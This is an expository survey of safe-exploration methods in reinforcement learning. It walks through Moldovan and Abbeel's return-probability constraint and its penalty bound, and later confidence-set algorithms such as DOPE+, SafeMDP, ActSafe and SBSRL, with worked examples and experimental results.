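Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe the condition as a guarantee that the agent can get home whenever someone stops it. The formula is weaker because it averages over the recall time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a plan to stay near home for 390 steps and then drive off a cliff has a return probability of just over 0.98, since the recall will probably come before the agent reaches the cliff. Their method also works with a fixed recall time, and they mention a stricter variant in which the agent must get home within a set number of steps.

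In another respect, the condition is stricter than necessary. The return policy is a fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, so it doesn't use what the agent learns on the way out. An agent that could use new information to adapt its return route would have at least as good a chance of getting back.

The condition also treats every irreversible change as a loss. In Heaven or Hell it would forbid both actions, because the agent cannot return from Heaven either.

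### Three simpler definitions that fail

Safety is a property of a policy rather than of individual states, because it also depends on how often the agent visits each state. If an action traps the robot once in ten attempts on average, a policy that uses it once can be safe at level 0.9, but a policy that repeats it forever is certain to trap the robot eventually. Other methods take the much simpler approach of marking some states as safe and keeping the agent out of the rest.

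A definition of safety must also require more than that a way home exists in every environment the agent considers possible. In Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample, the agent can move to a state from which exactly one of two routes leads home, and it believes each route is equally likely to be the right one. It can't recover from a wrong choice, so its chance of getting home is 0.5.

The subtlest mistake is to average the dynamics before computing the return probability. Suppose a robot is outside a door that is either permanently unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. Its chance of getting in is 0.5. In the averaged environment, however, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, independently of earlier pushes, so a robot that keeps pushing gets in with probability 1. Averaging treats the robot's uncertainty about a fixed fact as randomness that is redrawn on every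 push, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

### Replacing the belief with a penalty

The correct definition is hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given safety level is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for it would also solve many other problems for which no efficient method is known. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause holds if at least one of its three conditions is true.

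In their construction, each clause is like a row of three stepping stones, and the agent has to cross every row to get home. It can move on from a stone only if the stone's condition is true, and its belief gives every assignment of true and false to the variables the same probability. The agent has some chance of getting home if and only if some assignment makes at least one condition true in every row, and such an assignment solves the puzzle. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion environments to consider.

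Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by computing a lower bound on the return probability instead. If the bound reaches the safety level, so does the true value, and the only loss is that the agent turns down some plans that were safe. The bound comes from a theorem about any total reward that lies between 0 and 1 on average in every possible environment, as a probability does. Write $P$ for the true transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, $\bar P$ for their average under the belief $\beta$, and $\bar r$ for the average reward. $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Then for every policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$,

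$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s,\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\bar P}_{s,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(\bar r_{S_t,A_t} + \sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big)\Big],$$

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - \bar P_{s,a,s'}\big)\Big].$$

The left side involves every environment in the belief. The right side involves only one, the averaged environment, with a penalty $\sigma$ added to the reward at each step. The penalty is never positive. (The conference version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper prints max in place of min, a slip that would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

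The proof starts from an exact correction. Averaged dynamics give the wrong answer because the probability of reaching a state and the value of being there can vary together from one environment to another. Adding

$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(P_{s,a,s'} - \bar P_{s,a,s'})\,V_{s'}\big]$$

to the reward at each step removes the error completely, where $V_{s'}$ is the value of state $s'$ in the environment in question. But this correction depends on the policy, and computing it means working out $V$ in every environment, which was the original difficulty. Since $V$ lies between 0 and 1, the worst case is easy to find. Where the true probability is lower than average, take $V$ to be 1, and where it is higher, take $V$ to be 0. What remains is $\sigma$.

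The penalty $\sigma$ measures the agent's uncertainty about the transition probabilities and excludes the randomness of the transitions themselves. If a move succeeds half of the time and the agent knows this, $P$ and $\bar P$ are equal and $\sigma$ is zero. If the move either always succeeds or always fails and the agent doesn't know which, $\sigma$ is −0.5.

### A worked example on a grid

Moldovan and Abbeel's simplest test environment is a rectangular grid in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. Under the agent's belief, an unseen square is equally likely to have any of the five heights, independently of the other squares. The agent can drop down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and if it tries to climb more, it stays where it is. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of all the neighbouring squares.

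In one of their examples, the agent can move east to a place with a lot of unseen terrain around it. The way back depends on a square whose height it doesn't know, and one of the five possible heights would block it. The return move is therefore possible with probability 0.8. The outcome of the move is either success or staying put, and each contributes to the penalty:

- Success has an average probability of 0.8. With probability 0.2 the move is impossible and the true value is 0, a shortfall of 0.8, which contributes $-0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.16$.
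- Staying put has an average probability of 0.2. With probability 0.8 the move is possible and the true value is 0, a shortfall of 0.2, which contributes $-0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.16$.

The total is $\sigma = -2(0.8)(0.2) = -0.32$. Let $v$ be the lower bound on the return probability. In the averaged environment, each attempt costs the penalty, gets the agent home with probability 0.8, and otherwise leaves it free to try again:

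$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{0.8-0.32}{0.8} = 0.6 .$$

Without the penalty, the same equation gives $v = 1$, the same mistake the robot at the door made. The true value is 0.8, so the bound with the penalty overestimates the probability of getting stuck, giving 0.4 instead of 0.2. In the experiment, the agent refused to move east at a safety level of 1 but moved east at levels of 0.6 and below. At a level of 0.7, it would reject the move even though the true value of 0.8 meets that level.

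Moldovan and Abbeel note that a penalty half as large would give a tight bound here. This is because the value of home is 1 in every environment, so uncertainty about reaching it adds nothing to the exact correction, and only the −0.16 for staying put is needed. A general bound has to be looser because it must hold for any values.

The bound gets looser on longer journeys. If the way home consists of $k$ independent moves, each possible with probability $q$, the true return probability is $q^k$, while the same calculation gives a bound of $1 - 2k(1-q)$, or zero if that is negative. With $q = 0.95$:

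| Uncertain moves on the way home | True return probability | Lower bound | Average dynamics without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that uses the bound will stay closer to well-known terrain than it has to. At a safety level of 0.98, it accepts a single uncertain move on the way home only if that move has at least about a 0.99 probability of being possible.

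### The two-step algorithm

To use the theorem, Moldovan and Abbeel have to write the return probability as a total reward. For the journey home, the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches home and the process then stops, so the expected total is the probability of getting there. For the outward journey, the recall is equally likely after every step, so they can replace the value of the agent's position at the recall with a reward at every step. This reward is $1-\gamma$ times the value of the agent's current position, and the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ per step.

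The return policy appears only in the first of these calculations, so the problem splits into two steps.

The agent finds the best return policy by ordinary planning in the averaged environment, with a reward of 1 at home and the penalty $\sigma$ everywhere else. This gives a lower bound $v_s$ on the probability of getting home from each state $s$. The same return policy is best from every state, so the agent can find it before it knows where it will be at the recall.

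**Solve for the exploration policy.** Find the policy with the most reward and exploration bonus, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}^{\gamma\bar P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\sum_t \big((1-\gamma)\,v_{S_t} + \gamma\,\sigma_{S_t,A_t}\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \text{safety level}.$$

The superscript $\gamma\bar P$ means that the process follows the averaged dynamics and ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The optimization problem is a constrained Markov decision process with the safety bound as its constraint. It becomes a linear program if the unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, because the bonus and the constraint are both weighted sums of those numbers.

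The agent then takes one action, observes the result, updates its belief, and does both calculations again. It stops when there are no bonuses left to collect. The solution to a constrained problem is often a policy that picks actions at random, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it sometimes made the agent wander. They therefore choose the action with the best safety value among those the policy might take.

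The method works with any exploration algorithm that uses bonuses. As a side effect, the penalty makes the agent avoid uncertain actions on the way out even when they can do no harm. For example, trying at the start to climb a slope that is climbable with probability 0.5 lowers the safety bound by about 0.5, even though the worst result may be that the agent stays where it is.

### A home that moves with the agent

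At the start of each round, Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm sets $s_0$ to the current state. After the first step, the constraint therefore concerns getting back to that state rather than to where the agent originally started. Moldovan and Abbeel don't discuss how this affects the guarantee over a whole run.

At a safety level of 1 it does no harm, because an agent that can certainly get back from each state to the one before can certainly get back to the beginning. Moldovan and Abbeel presented an earlier version of the method that uses this level. In that version, a move is safe if the agent can definitely undo it later, given the heights it has seen, so the agent always stays in a region where it can get from any square to any other.

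At a safety level below 1, the guarantee no longer carries over from one step to the next. Suppose a rover comes to a series of ledges, each with a 2% chance that it can't climb back up, and it can find out only by trying. With home fixed at the starting point, the rover could cross one ledge at a safety level of 0.98, but not a second, since $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$. If home moves with the rover, the calculation no longer includes the ledges behind it, so it can keep crossing new ones. After 35 ledges, its chance of getting back to the start is 0.49, although every plan was safe at level 0.98. The bound overstates the risk of a single uncertain move by a factor of two, so in practice the rover would accept only ledges with a risk of at most 1%. At 1% per ledge, its chance of getting back to the start would fall to a half after 69 ledges.

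Fixing home at the start would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the rover learns right after each drop whether it can climb back. Each time it finds that it can, its return probability goes back up to 1 and the next plan can take another 2% risk. The chance that it gets over 35 ledges without being cut off is again 0.49. A fixed home would, however, change what the rover does once it knows it is cut off. No plan would then satisfy the constraint, and under the earlier version of the method, the rover should give up exploring and do whatever is safest. With a moving home, a rover at the bottom of a crater can still satisfy the constraint, since it can easily get back to the bottom. Plaut and colleagues criticise other learning theory for the same defect. If an agent is judged only on how well it does from its present state, one that has entered Hell counts as a success, because all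 of its actions are equally good from then on.

The recall time also limits the guarantee. In their Mars simulation, Moldovan and Abbeel used $\gamma = 0.999$, so recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average, but they ran the rover for 15,000. In the first plan, a recall after step 15,000 has a probability of about three in ten million, so the plan's guarantee has practically no bearing on the end of the run.

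Repeating a small risk eventually makes failure almost certain. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points on each successful trip through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys it, or 80 points per trip on a longer route without the crowd. On any single trip, the short route earns more on average, at about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it makes an average of 99 successful deliveries before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points in all. A robot on the long route passes that total on its 112th trip. To address the total number of failures in training, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) analyses a failure allowance for each policy that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ as training goes on. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level could similarly be raised towards 1 over time, but exploration would be slower.

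### Exploring grids and Mars

On randomly generated grids of 100 to 1,600 squares, some of them blocked by walls, the agent with the safety constraint explored more of the map than agents without it. Moldovan and Abbeel call this somewhat counterintuitive, since a constraint normally makes an objective harder to achieve. The unconstrained agents explored less because they jumped into pits for a bonus and couldn't get out. In another example, the safe agent avoided a move at first because it could see no way back, explored elsewhere, and made the move once it had seen a return path.

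Their larger experiment simulates a rover on a real piece of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1, divided into a 50×100 grid of squares 20 metres wide. The rover is modelled on NASA's Mars Science Laboratory, which could climb slopes of only 5 degrees without slipping but would stay upright on slopes of up to 45 degrees. It can therefore drive down many slopes that it can't drive back up. Radio signals take so long that it would travel about 20 metres at top speed before new instructions arrived from Earth, so it has to choose safe routes on its own.

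The rover's initial belief about the terrain came from satellite measurements accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Under this belief, the heights of the squares were independent and normally distributed around those measurements. The rover refined the belief with its own sensors, which were more precise at close range. Moldovan and Abbeel measured the rover's progress by how much it reduced the entropy of the height map, meaning its uncertainty about the terrain. Each run had 15,000 steps.

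| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| Level 0.98 with average dynamics and no penalty | About as poor as with no constraint | 2.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the strictest constraint more than doubled what the rover learned, and a safety level of 0.70 increased it elevenfold. A safety level of 1 was no longer possible, as one would expect, because with normally distributed heights there is always some chance that a slope is too steep.

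The row without the penalty is the best evidence for the theory. The rover in that row had a nominal safety level of 0.98 but did no better than one with no constraint. Averaging the dynamics was enough to make the constraint useless, though the mistake looks like a technicality in the door example.

The experiment gives much less evidence about safety. Moldovan and Abbeel report what the rover learned, but not how often it could have returned to its starting point or to any earlier position. Their figures therefore do not show whether a safety level of 0.98 meant a return rate of 98%, or how much the moving home mattered over 15,000 steps. They also give only one figure per safety level, for a single piece of terrain, and do not indicate how much it would vary between runs.

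### Dependence on the belief

These calculations all depend on the agent's belief about the terrain, which may be wrong. In the worked example, the return probability under the belief is 0.8, and the method gives a lower bound of 0.6. If half the squares in the actual terrain were too steep, the agent's real chance of getting home would be 0.5, which is below that bound. The theorem would still be true, because it bounds only the return probability under the belief.

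*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) objects that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must know beforehand how the visible features of a state determine what will happen there. On the grid, it knows that it can climb at most one level, and on Mars, it knows that slopes of up to 5 degrees are passable. It is uncertain only about the heights. If the rover met soft sand on a gentle slope, its calculated probability of return would still be high, because no environment in its belief contains sand.

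The agent needs some knowledge of this kind to recognise a danger before meeting it. Most earlier methods treated the uncertainty about each action separately, which makes the calculations easier, but the agent then learns nothing about a cliff until it has gone over the edge. Moldovan and Abbeel allow the uncertainties to be correlated. On the grid, the agent learns something about every move into and out of a square by seeing that square's height, so it can judge a return path that it has never travelled.

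A cautious belief doesn't solve the problem either. The wider the range of environments the agent considers possible, the larger the penalties become and the fewer plans reach the safety level. An agent that knows almost nothing won't explore at all. The designer therefore has to be right about the environment for the agent to be safe, and specific about it for the agent to explore. This is reasonable for Martian terrain, since satellites have measured it and the physics of slopes is well understood. It is much harder to write down an honest belief about how a humanoid robot falls.

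### A linear program at every step

The agent solves both planning problems again before every action. With 5,000 squares and moves in eight directions, the exploration problem has about 40,000 unknowns. At the planning times above, a run of 15,000 steps at level 0.98 takes about 24 hours of computation, compared with 7 hours for the unconstrained rover. Six seconds of planning is fast enough for a rover that covers 20 metres in the 17 minutes between instructions, but a humanoid robot that issues 50 commands a second has only 0.02 seconds for each, about 1/300 of that planning time.

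Faster computers and solvers than those of 2012 would shorten these times considerably, but the number of states is a worse problem because the method needs a list of them. A robot with 20 joints has $10^{20}$ combinations of joint angles if each angle is divided into only ten values, without counting speeds. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, conclude that the method is limited to small, discrete problems in which exact planning is easy. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees that the agent can return, with less computation, for environments without random noise. Its method is one of a group of later ones that replace the belief with confidence sets.

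Eysenbach and colleagues keep the idea of a return policy but drop the belief. Their agent learns two policies together, one for the task and one for getting back to the starting position. It also learns a function that predicts how well a return will go after each possible action. If a successful return earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, this prediction is an estimate of the return probability. When the prediction is too low for the action the task policy proposes, the agent goes back to the starting position instead of taking that action. The destination is always the original starting position, so the estimate refers to the same place wherever the agent is. To account for uncertainty, they train several copies of the function from different random initializations, and a cautious agent turns back if any copy gives a low value.

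In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut how often someone had to rescue the agent by 78%, without making it slower to solve the task. The method also worked on simulated robots with continuous movements, for which Moldovan and Abbeel's linear program would be infeasible. On a task in which an arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the agent needed half as many rescues as an ordinary agent and eventually earned the same reward.

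It has no guarantee, however, because it lacks the belief that Moldovan and Abbeel's method uses. Early in training, its predictions are poor, and the agent finds out that a state is irreversible by getting stuck in it and failing to return several times in a row. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent can avoid a crater it has never entered because someone has specified beforehand how steep a slope it can climb.

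## Estimating safety from a learned model and its confidence bounds

Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee holds only if the belief behind it is right, and Eysenbach and colleagues lost the guarantee when they dropped the belief. Methods based on confidence sets keep the set of all environments compatible with the data and run a policy only if it would be safe in all of them. They don't need to specify how likely each environment is, and the policy is safe as long as the true environment is in the set.

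The general procedure is a loop:

1. Fit a model of the environment to the data collected so far.
2. Form the confidence set $\mathcal{F}_n$ around the model, wide enough to contain the true environment with probability at least $1-\delta$.
3. Compute the candidate policy's expected cost in the worst environment in the set.
4. Run the candidate for an episode if this worst cost is within the limit, $\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}[C] \le d$. Otherwise, try another candidate or fall back on a policy known to be safe.
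5. Add the new episode to the data, which usually shrinks the set, and start again.

The hard parts are making the set narrow enough to be useful and finding the worst environment in it.

### Counting transitions

If there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can learn the environment by counting. Suppose it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times. Its estimate $\bar P(s')$ of the probability of moving to $s'$ is the share of those times that it ended up there. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, use the empirical Bernstein bound to put a margin around each estimate:

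$$\epsilon(s') = 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar P(s')\,\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{n-1}} + \frac{14\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. All four appear in the logarithm because the margins must hold for every state, action, step and episode at once. The confidence set contains every environment whose transition probabilities are all within these margins.

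Searching this set for the most dangerous environment would be laborious, so Yu and colleagues make the costs higher instead. They add one amount to the cost of each step for the uncertainty about the cost itself, and another, $U$, for the uncertainty about where the action leads. In DOPE, the earlier algorithm that they improve on,

$$U(s,a) = 2H\sum_{s'}\epsilon(s') .$$

Any two environments in the set differ by at most $2\epsilon(s')$ in the probability of reaching $s'$. If each step costs at most 1, the remaining cost is at most $H$, so $U$ covers the largest error that one transition can cause. With these additions, a policy's expected cost in any environment in the set is at least its true expected cost. The algorithm can therefore check the limit in any one of these environments.

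The additions are large at first. For example, an environment might have 3 states, 2 actions, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, with $\delta = 0.05$, and an action that leads to either of two states about equally often. After 10,000 tries of that action, the agent's estimates of these two probabilities are each accurate to within 0.07. But $U$ is still about 9.4 for a step whose true cost is at most 1, so almost no policy passes. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, replaces the factor $2H$ with $8\sqrt H$, plus terms that matter less in long runs. This is possible because errors at different steps of an episode do not all have their largest possible effect together. For 500 steps per episode, the factor falls from 1,000 to 179.

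In each episode, DOPE+ solves a linear program for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the increased cost within the limit. It also adds a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions, so that caution about cost doesn't stop the agent from exploring. With probability at least $1-14\delta$, every policy it runs in the $K$ episodes has an expected cost within the limit. In simulations of a three-state problem with 30 steps per episode, neither DOPE nor DOPE+ broke the limit in 200,000 episodes, and DOPE+ gave up less reward.

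### The need for a safe start

In the first episodes, DOPE+ runs a baseline policy already known to be safe. It doesn't solve its linear program yet, because the increased costs would rule out every policy. All of the methods below also start from a policy or a set of states known to be safe.

Before the first episode, the confidence set contains every environment the designer considers possible. If every policy, including standing still, is harmful in at least one of these environments, no policy is safe in all of them. The agent then can't safely collect the data that would shrink the set. More computation or a better algorithm would not help, because the agent lacks information about its environment.

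Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that the constraint must have some regularity, as well as the agent having a safe start. If safety could change arbitrarily from one state to the next, the agent could not tell whether a state was safe without entering it.

The baseline also has to be safe by some margin. Let $\Delta$ be the cost limit minus the baseline's expected cost. DOPE+ runs the baseline for a number of episodes proportional to $H^3S^2A/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A baseline only just below the limit therefore delays exploration for a long time, as in Amani and colleagues' result.

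Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost exactly. In practice, someone has to estimate it from test episodes before learning can start, using Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound. The theoretical analysis does not include these episodes in the data the method needs.

### Gaussian processes and SafeMDP

Counting visits does not work for a robot with continuous joint angles, because it never visits exactly the same state twice. The agent has to generalise from nearby states, and work with proofs usually uses Gaussian processes for this. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses its mean function and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Given noisy measurements, the process provides a prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ at every point $z$, measured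 or not.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* models the height of Martian terrain with a Gaussian process whose standard deviation is 10 metres before any measurement. With the paper's kernel, one precise measurement reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 metres at a point one metre away, but only to about 8.5 metres at a point 14.5 metres away.

The confidence interval at each point is the prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the interval to hold for an unknown function, the designer has to assume a bound $B$ on the function's norm, which measures how large and rough the function is relative to the kernel. A larger $B$ allows larger and rougher functions and gives wider intervals.

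SafeMDP, the algorithm in that paper, uses these intervals to grow a set of safe states. The agent knows where every action leads, and there is no randomness in its movements. What it doesn't know is a safety value $r(s)$, which must stay above a threshold $h$. Suppose $r$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $l(s')$ is the lower end of the interval at a state $s'$ already in the set. Then another state $s$ satisfies the constraint if

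$$l(s') - L\cdot \text{distance}(s,s') \ \ge\ h .$$

The agent adds $s$ to the set only if it can also reach $s$ and return to the earlier set through safe states. It then looks for states in the set where a favourable measurement would show that new states are safe, travels to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, and measures there.

The SafeMDP theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The error probability $\delta$ covers the whole run. This avoids a problem with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, in which the rover can take a new 2% risk at every ledge because its home state moves.

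The experiment lacked this advantage, although its rover took no unsafe action in 525 iterations and explored over 80% of the safely reachable area on a simulated patch of Mars, 120 metres by 70. Versions that ignored either the slope limit or the need for a way back got stuck or attempted an unsafe move. The theorem sets the width of the intervals through a factor $\beta_t$, which is over 238,000 at iteration 525 for $\delta = 0.05$, but the experiment used 2. Since the width grows with the square root of $\beta_t$, the intervals were more than 300 times narrower than the proof requires. According to the paper, the smaller value is meant to give safety at each iteration, not over all of them together. The risk can therefore build up again, as it does for the rover on the ledges.

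### GoOSE and the cost of exploring everything

SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, even if the agent needs only a small part of it. Turchetta and colleagues illustrate this inefficiency with an optimisation problem in which an earlier algorithm that takes the same approach keeps taking measurements along the edge of the safe region, even though the best point is already known to be safe.

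GoOSE is an add-on for an ordinary algorithm that doesn't account for safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe with high probability and an optimistic set of states that might still turn out to be safe. The ordinary algorithm suggests a state from the optimistic set. If that state is also in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If not, GoOSE takes safe measurements that are informative about the state until it can either certify the state as safe or rule it out. If GoOSE rules it out, the ordinary algorithm has to suggest another state.

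GoOSE also infers more from each measurement. Suppose the states form a chain in which the safety of each one implies the safety of the next. SafeMDP extends its safe set by one state per iteration, so it needs $m-1$ iterations for a chain of $m$ states, while GoOSE follows the implications to the end of the chain in one iteration.

### ActSafe and unknown dynamics

SafeMDP and GoOSE don't apply to a walking robot, where the main difficulty is predicting what the robot's actions will do. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the Gaussian process to model the dynamics, predicting the next state from the current state and action. The confidence set contains every dynamics function that has stayed within the model's confidence intervals in all episodes so far.

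The starting point is a set of policies known to be safe. A new policy joins the set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ already in it:

$$\max_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi',f}[C] + D(\pi,\pi') \ \le\ d ,$$

where $D$ bounds how much the expected cost can change when the agent switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$. As the model becomes more certain, the worst cost of each policy falls, and there is room for policies further away.

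ActSafe therefore spends a fixed number of episodes only on exploration. During these episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that visits the most uncertain parts of the model. It starts looking for reward only afterward. The ActSafe paper argues that an agent that seeks reward from the beginning can get stuck, because the best policy may be outside the initial safe set and the agent may never learn enough to include it.

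As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used in training keeps expected cost within the limit. They also bound the number of exploration episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward among the policies the expansion can reach. This bound contains the factor $H^6/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies the bound by at least 64. They describe their result as the first guarantee of both safety and finite sample complexity for model-based learning of this kind in continuous spaces.

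The exact algorithm is hard to run because it has to maintain the set of safe policies and find the worst dynamics for each, so As and colleagues approximate the worst case in their experiments. They tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small tasks in which the agent swings up a pole. ActSafe incurred no safety costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model did incur safety costs but ended with a higher reward.

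For tasks where the agent sees only camera images, ActSafe replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data before it had to be safe. After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit much less than the other methods, but still did so once in a navigation task with sparse rewards. The warm-up was less than 5% of the data, but on a real machine without supervision, most of the damage could happen during it.

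### Replacing the worst case with random models

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random dynamics models from a Gaussian process before training and requires the candidate policy to be safe in each one, which avoids a search for the worst environment. If one of the models is very close to the true dynamics, a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality, even if we don't know which model is the close one.

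The safety proof rests on three assumptions:

- The noise in the dynamics is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The true dynamics differ from the designer's initial model by a function whose norm is at most a known number $B$.
- At least one policy has an expected cost of at most $d-\Delta$ in every environment that the initial model and $B$ allow.

The number of models follows from the same reasoning as the number of test episodes without a failure. Let $q$ be a lower bound on the probability that one random model is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. All $M$ models miss with probability at most $(1-q)^M$, so

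$$M \ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \exp\!\Big(-d_x\big(\tfrac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\big)\Big)$$

is enough to keep this below $\delta$. Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables. The function $\phi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, since $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function from the process, with mean zero, stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere.

The number of state variables is in the exponent, which makes $M$ explode. With $B = 1$, $\phi(\zeta) = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$:

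| State variables | Probability that one model is close | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | about 5,400 |
| 7 | 0.000000025 | about 119 million |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because $\zeta$ has to be tiny. To make up for the difference between the closest model and reality, SBSRL lowers the cost limit by

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{H^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

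where $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This reduction must be smaller than $\Delta$, or the initial safe policy would no longer qualify. For one state variable, 100 steps, $C_{\max} = 1$, $\sigma_w = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 5$, $\zeta$ must be below 0.00005, and very few random functions come that close. A larger $\zeta$ needs fewer models but takes more off the cost limit.

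Given enough models, the safety theorem holds for all episodes at once. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy that passes the test in any episode has a true expected cost of at most $d$. SBSRL doesn't have to divide $\delta$ among the episodes because the initial draw determines whether a model is close to the truth. A model that starts close stays close, because SBSRL clips all the models to the current confidence intervals as data arrive, and if those intervals contain the truth, clipping can only bring a model nearer to it. The theorem covers every policy that passes, so SBSRL can search among them for the highest reward without weakening the guarantee.

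SBSRL also has no separate exploration phase. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the most reward among those that pass the safety test and visit enough uncertain territory. When no safe policy is uncertain enough, it stops exploring and returns the best safe policy. Under two further assumptions about the smoothness of the model, this happens within a number of episodes $n$ that satisfies

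$$n \ \ge\ \text{constant} \times \frac{\gamma_{nH}^{\,3}}{\varepsilon^2} ,$$

where $\gamma_{nH}$ is the most information that $n$ episodes could provide about the dynamics. For common kernels it grows slowly, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes a little more than four times as many episodes.

The returned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that is safe by some margin and reachable from an initial safe policy through small changes, without passing through an unsafe one. If the robot's best gait is a run, but every gait between walking and running makes it fall, the theorem allows SBSRL to return the best walk.

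### Thirty models, five networks and a race car

Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer models are enough in practice than the proof requires. They used 30 for the two pole-swinging tasks, to match the amount of computation ActSafe uses, and lowered the cost limit less than ActSafe required. In five training runs per task, SBSRL never exceeded the limit and earned close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

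They also compared three ways of drawing the models. Keeping the same models throughout, as in the theorem, led to no violations. Drawing new models in every episode led to small violations on one task, at most 0.025 on average against a limit of 1.5. Drawing each transition separately, which takes less computation, also led to no violations. They used this last method for the main results, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

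These results support checking several models, but they are weak evidence about expected cost because each figure is based on five test episodes per policy. Getting a useful margin from Hoeffding's inequality would take hundreds or thousands of episodes.

Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so for harder tasks Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks, each trained to predict the dynamics. They state that the theorems don't apply to this version, since nothing ensures that one of the five is close to the true dynamics. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the cost limit in every episode, while a similar method without pessimism exceeded it on some tasks. On one task they varied the number of networks. Five were enough, and more gave a wider safety margin but slightly less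 reward.

The hardware experiment used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. Seven numbers describe the car's state, but because of delays the model also needs recent measurements and commands, for a total of 45 inputs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact with the tyres. A safe but slow policy first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving. Learning then continued for 75 episodes in each of three runs. SBSRL achieved a higher reward than the initial policy and kept the cost within the limit throughout, while the version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs.

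### The price of never breaking the limit

An algorithm that is allowed to break the cost limit while it learns can try things that a strictly safe one must avoid. Theorists have worked out how much this freedom helps in problems with finitely many states, and the newest results are from early 2026.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many episodes are needed to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They consider two cases, one where the final policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$ and one where it may not exceed it at all. Neither guarantee covers the policies that run during training. Yu and colleagues add the uncertainty to the estimated cost, but Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm subtracts it, so the agent favors actions whose cost might turn out to be low.

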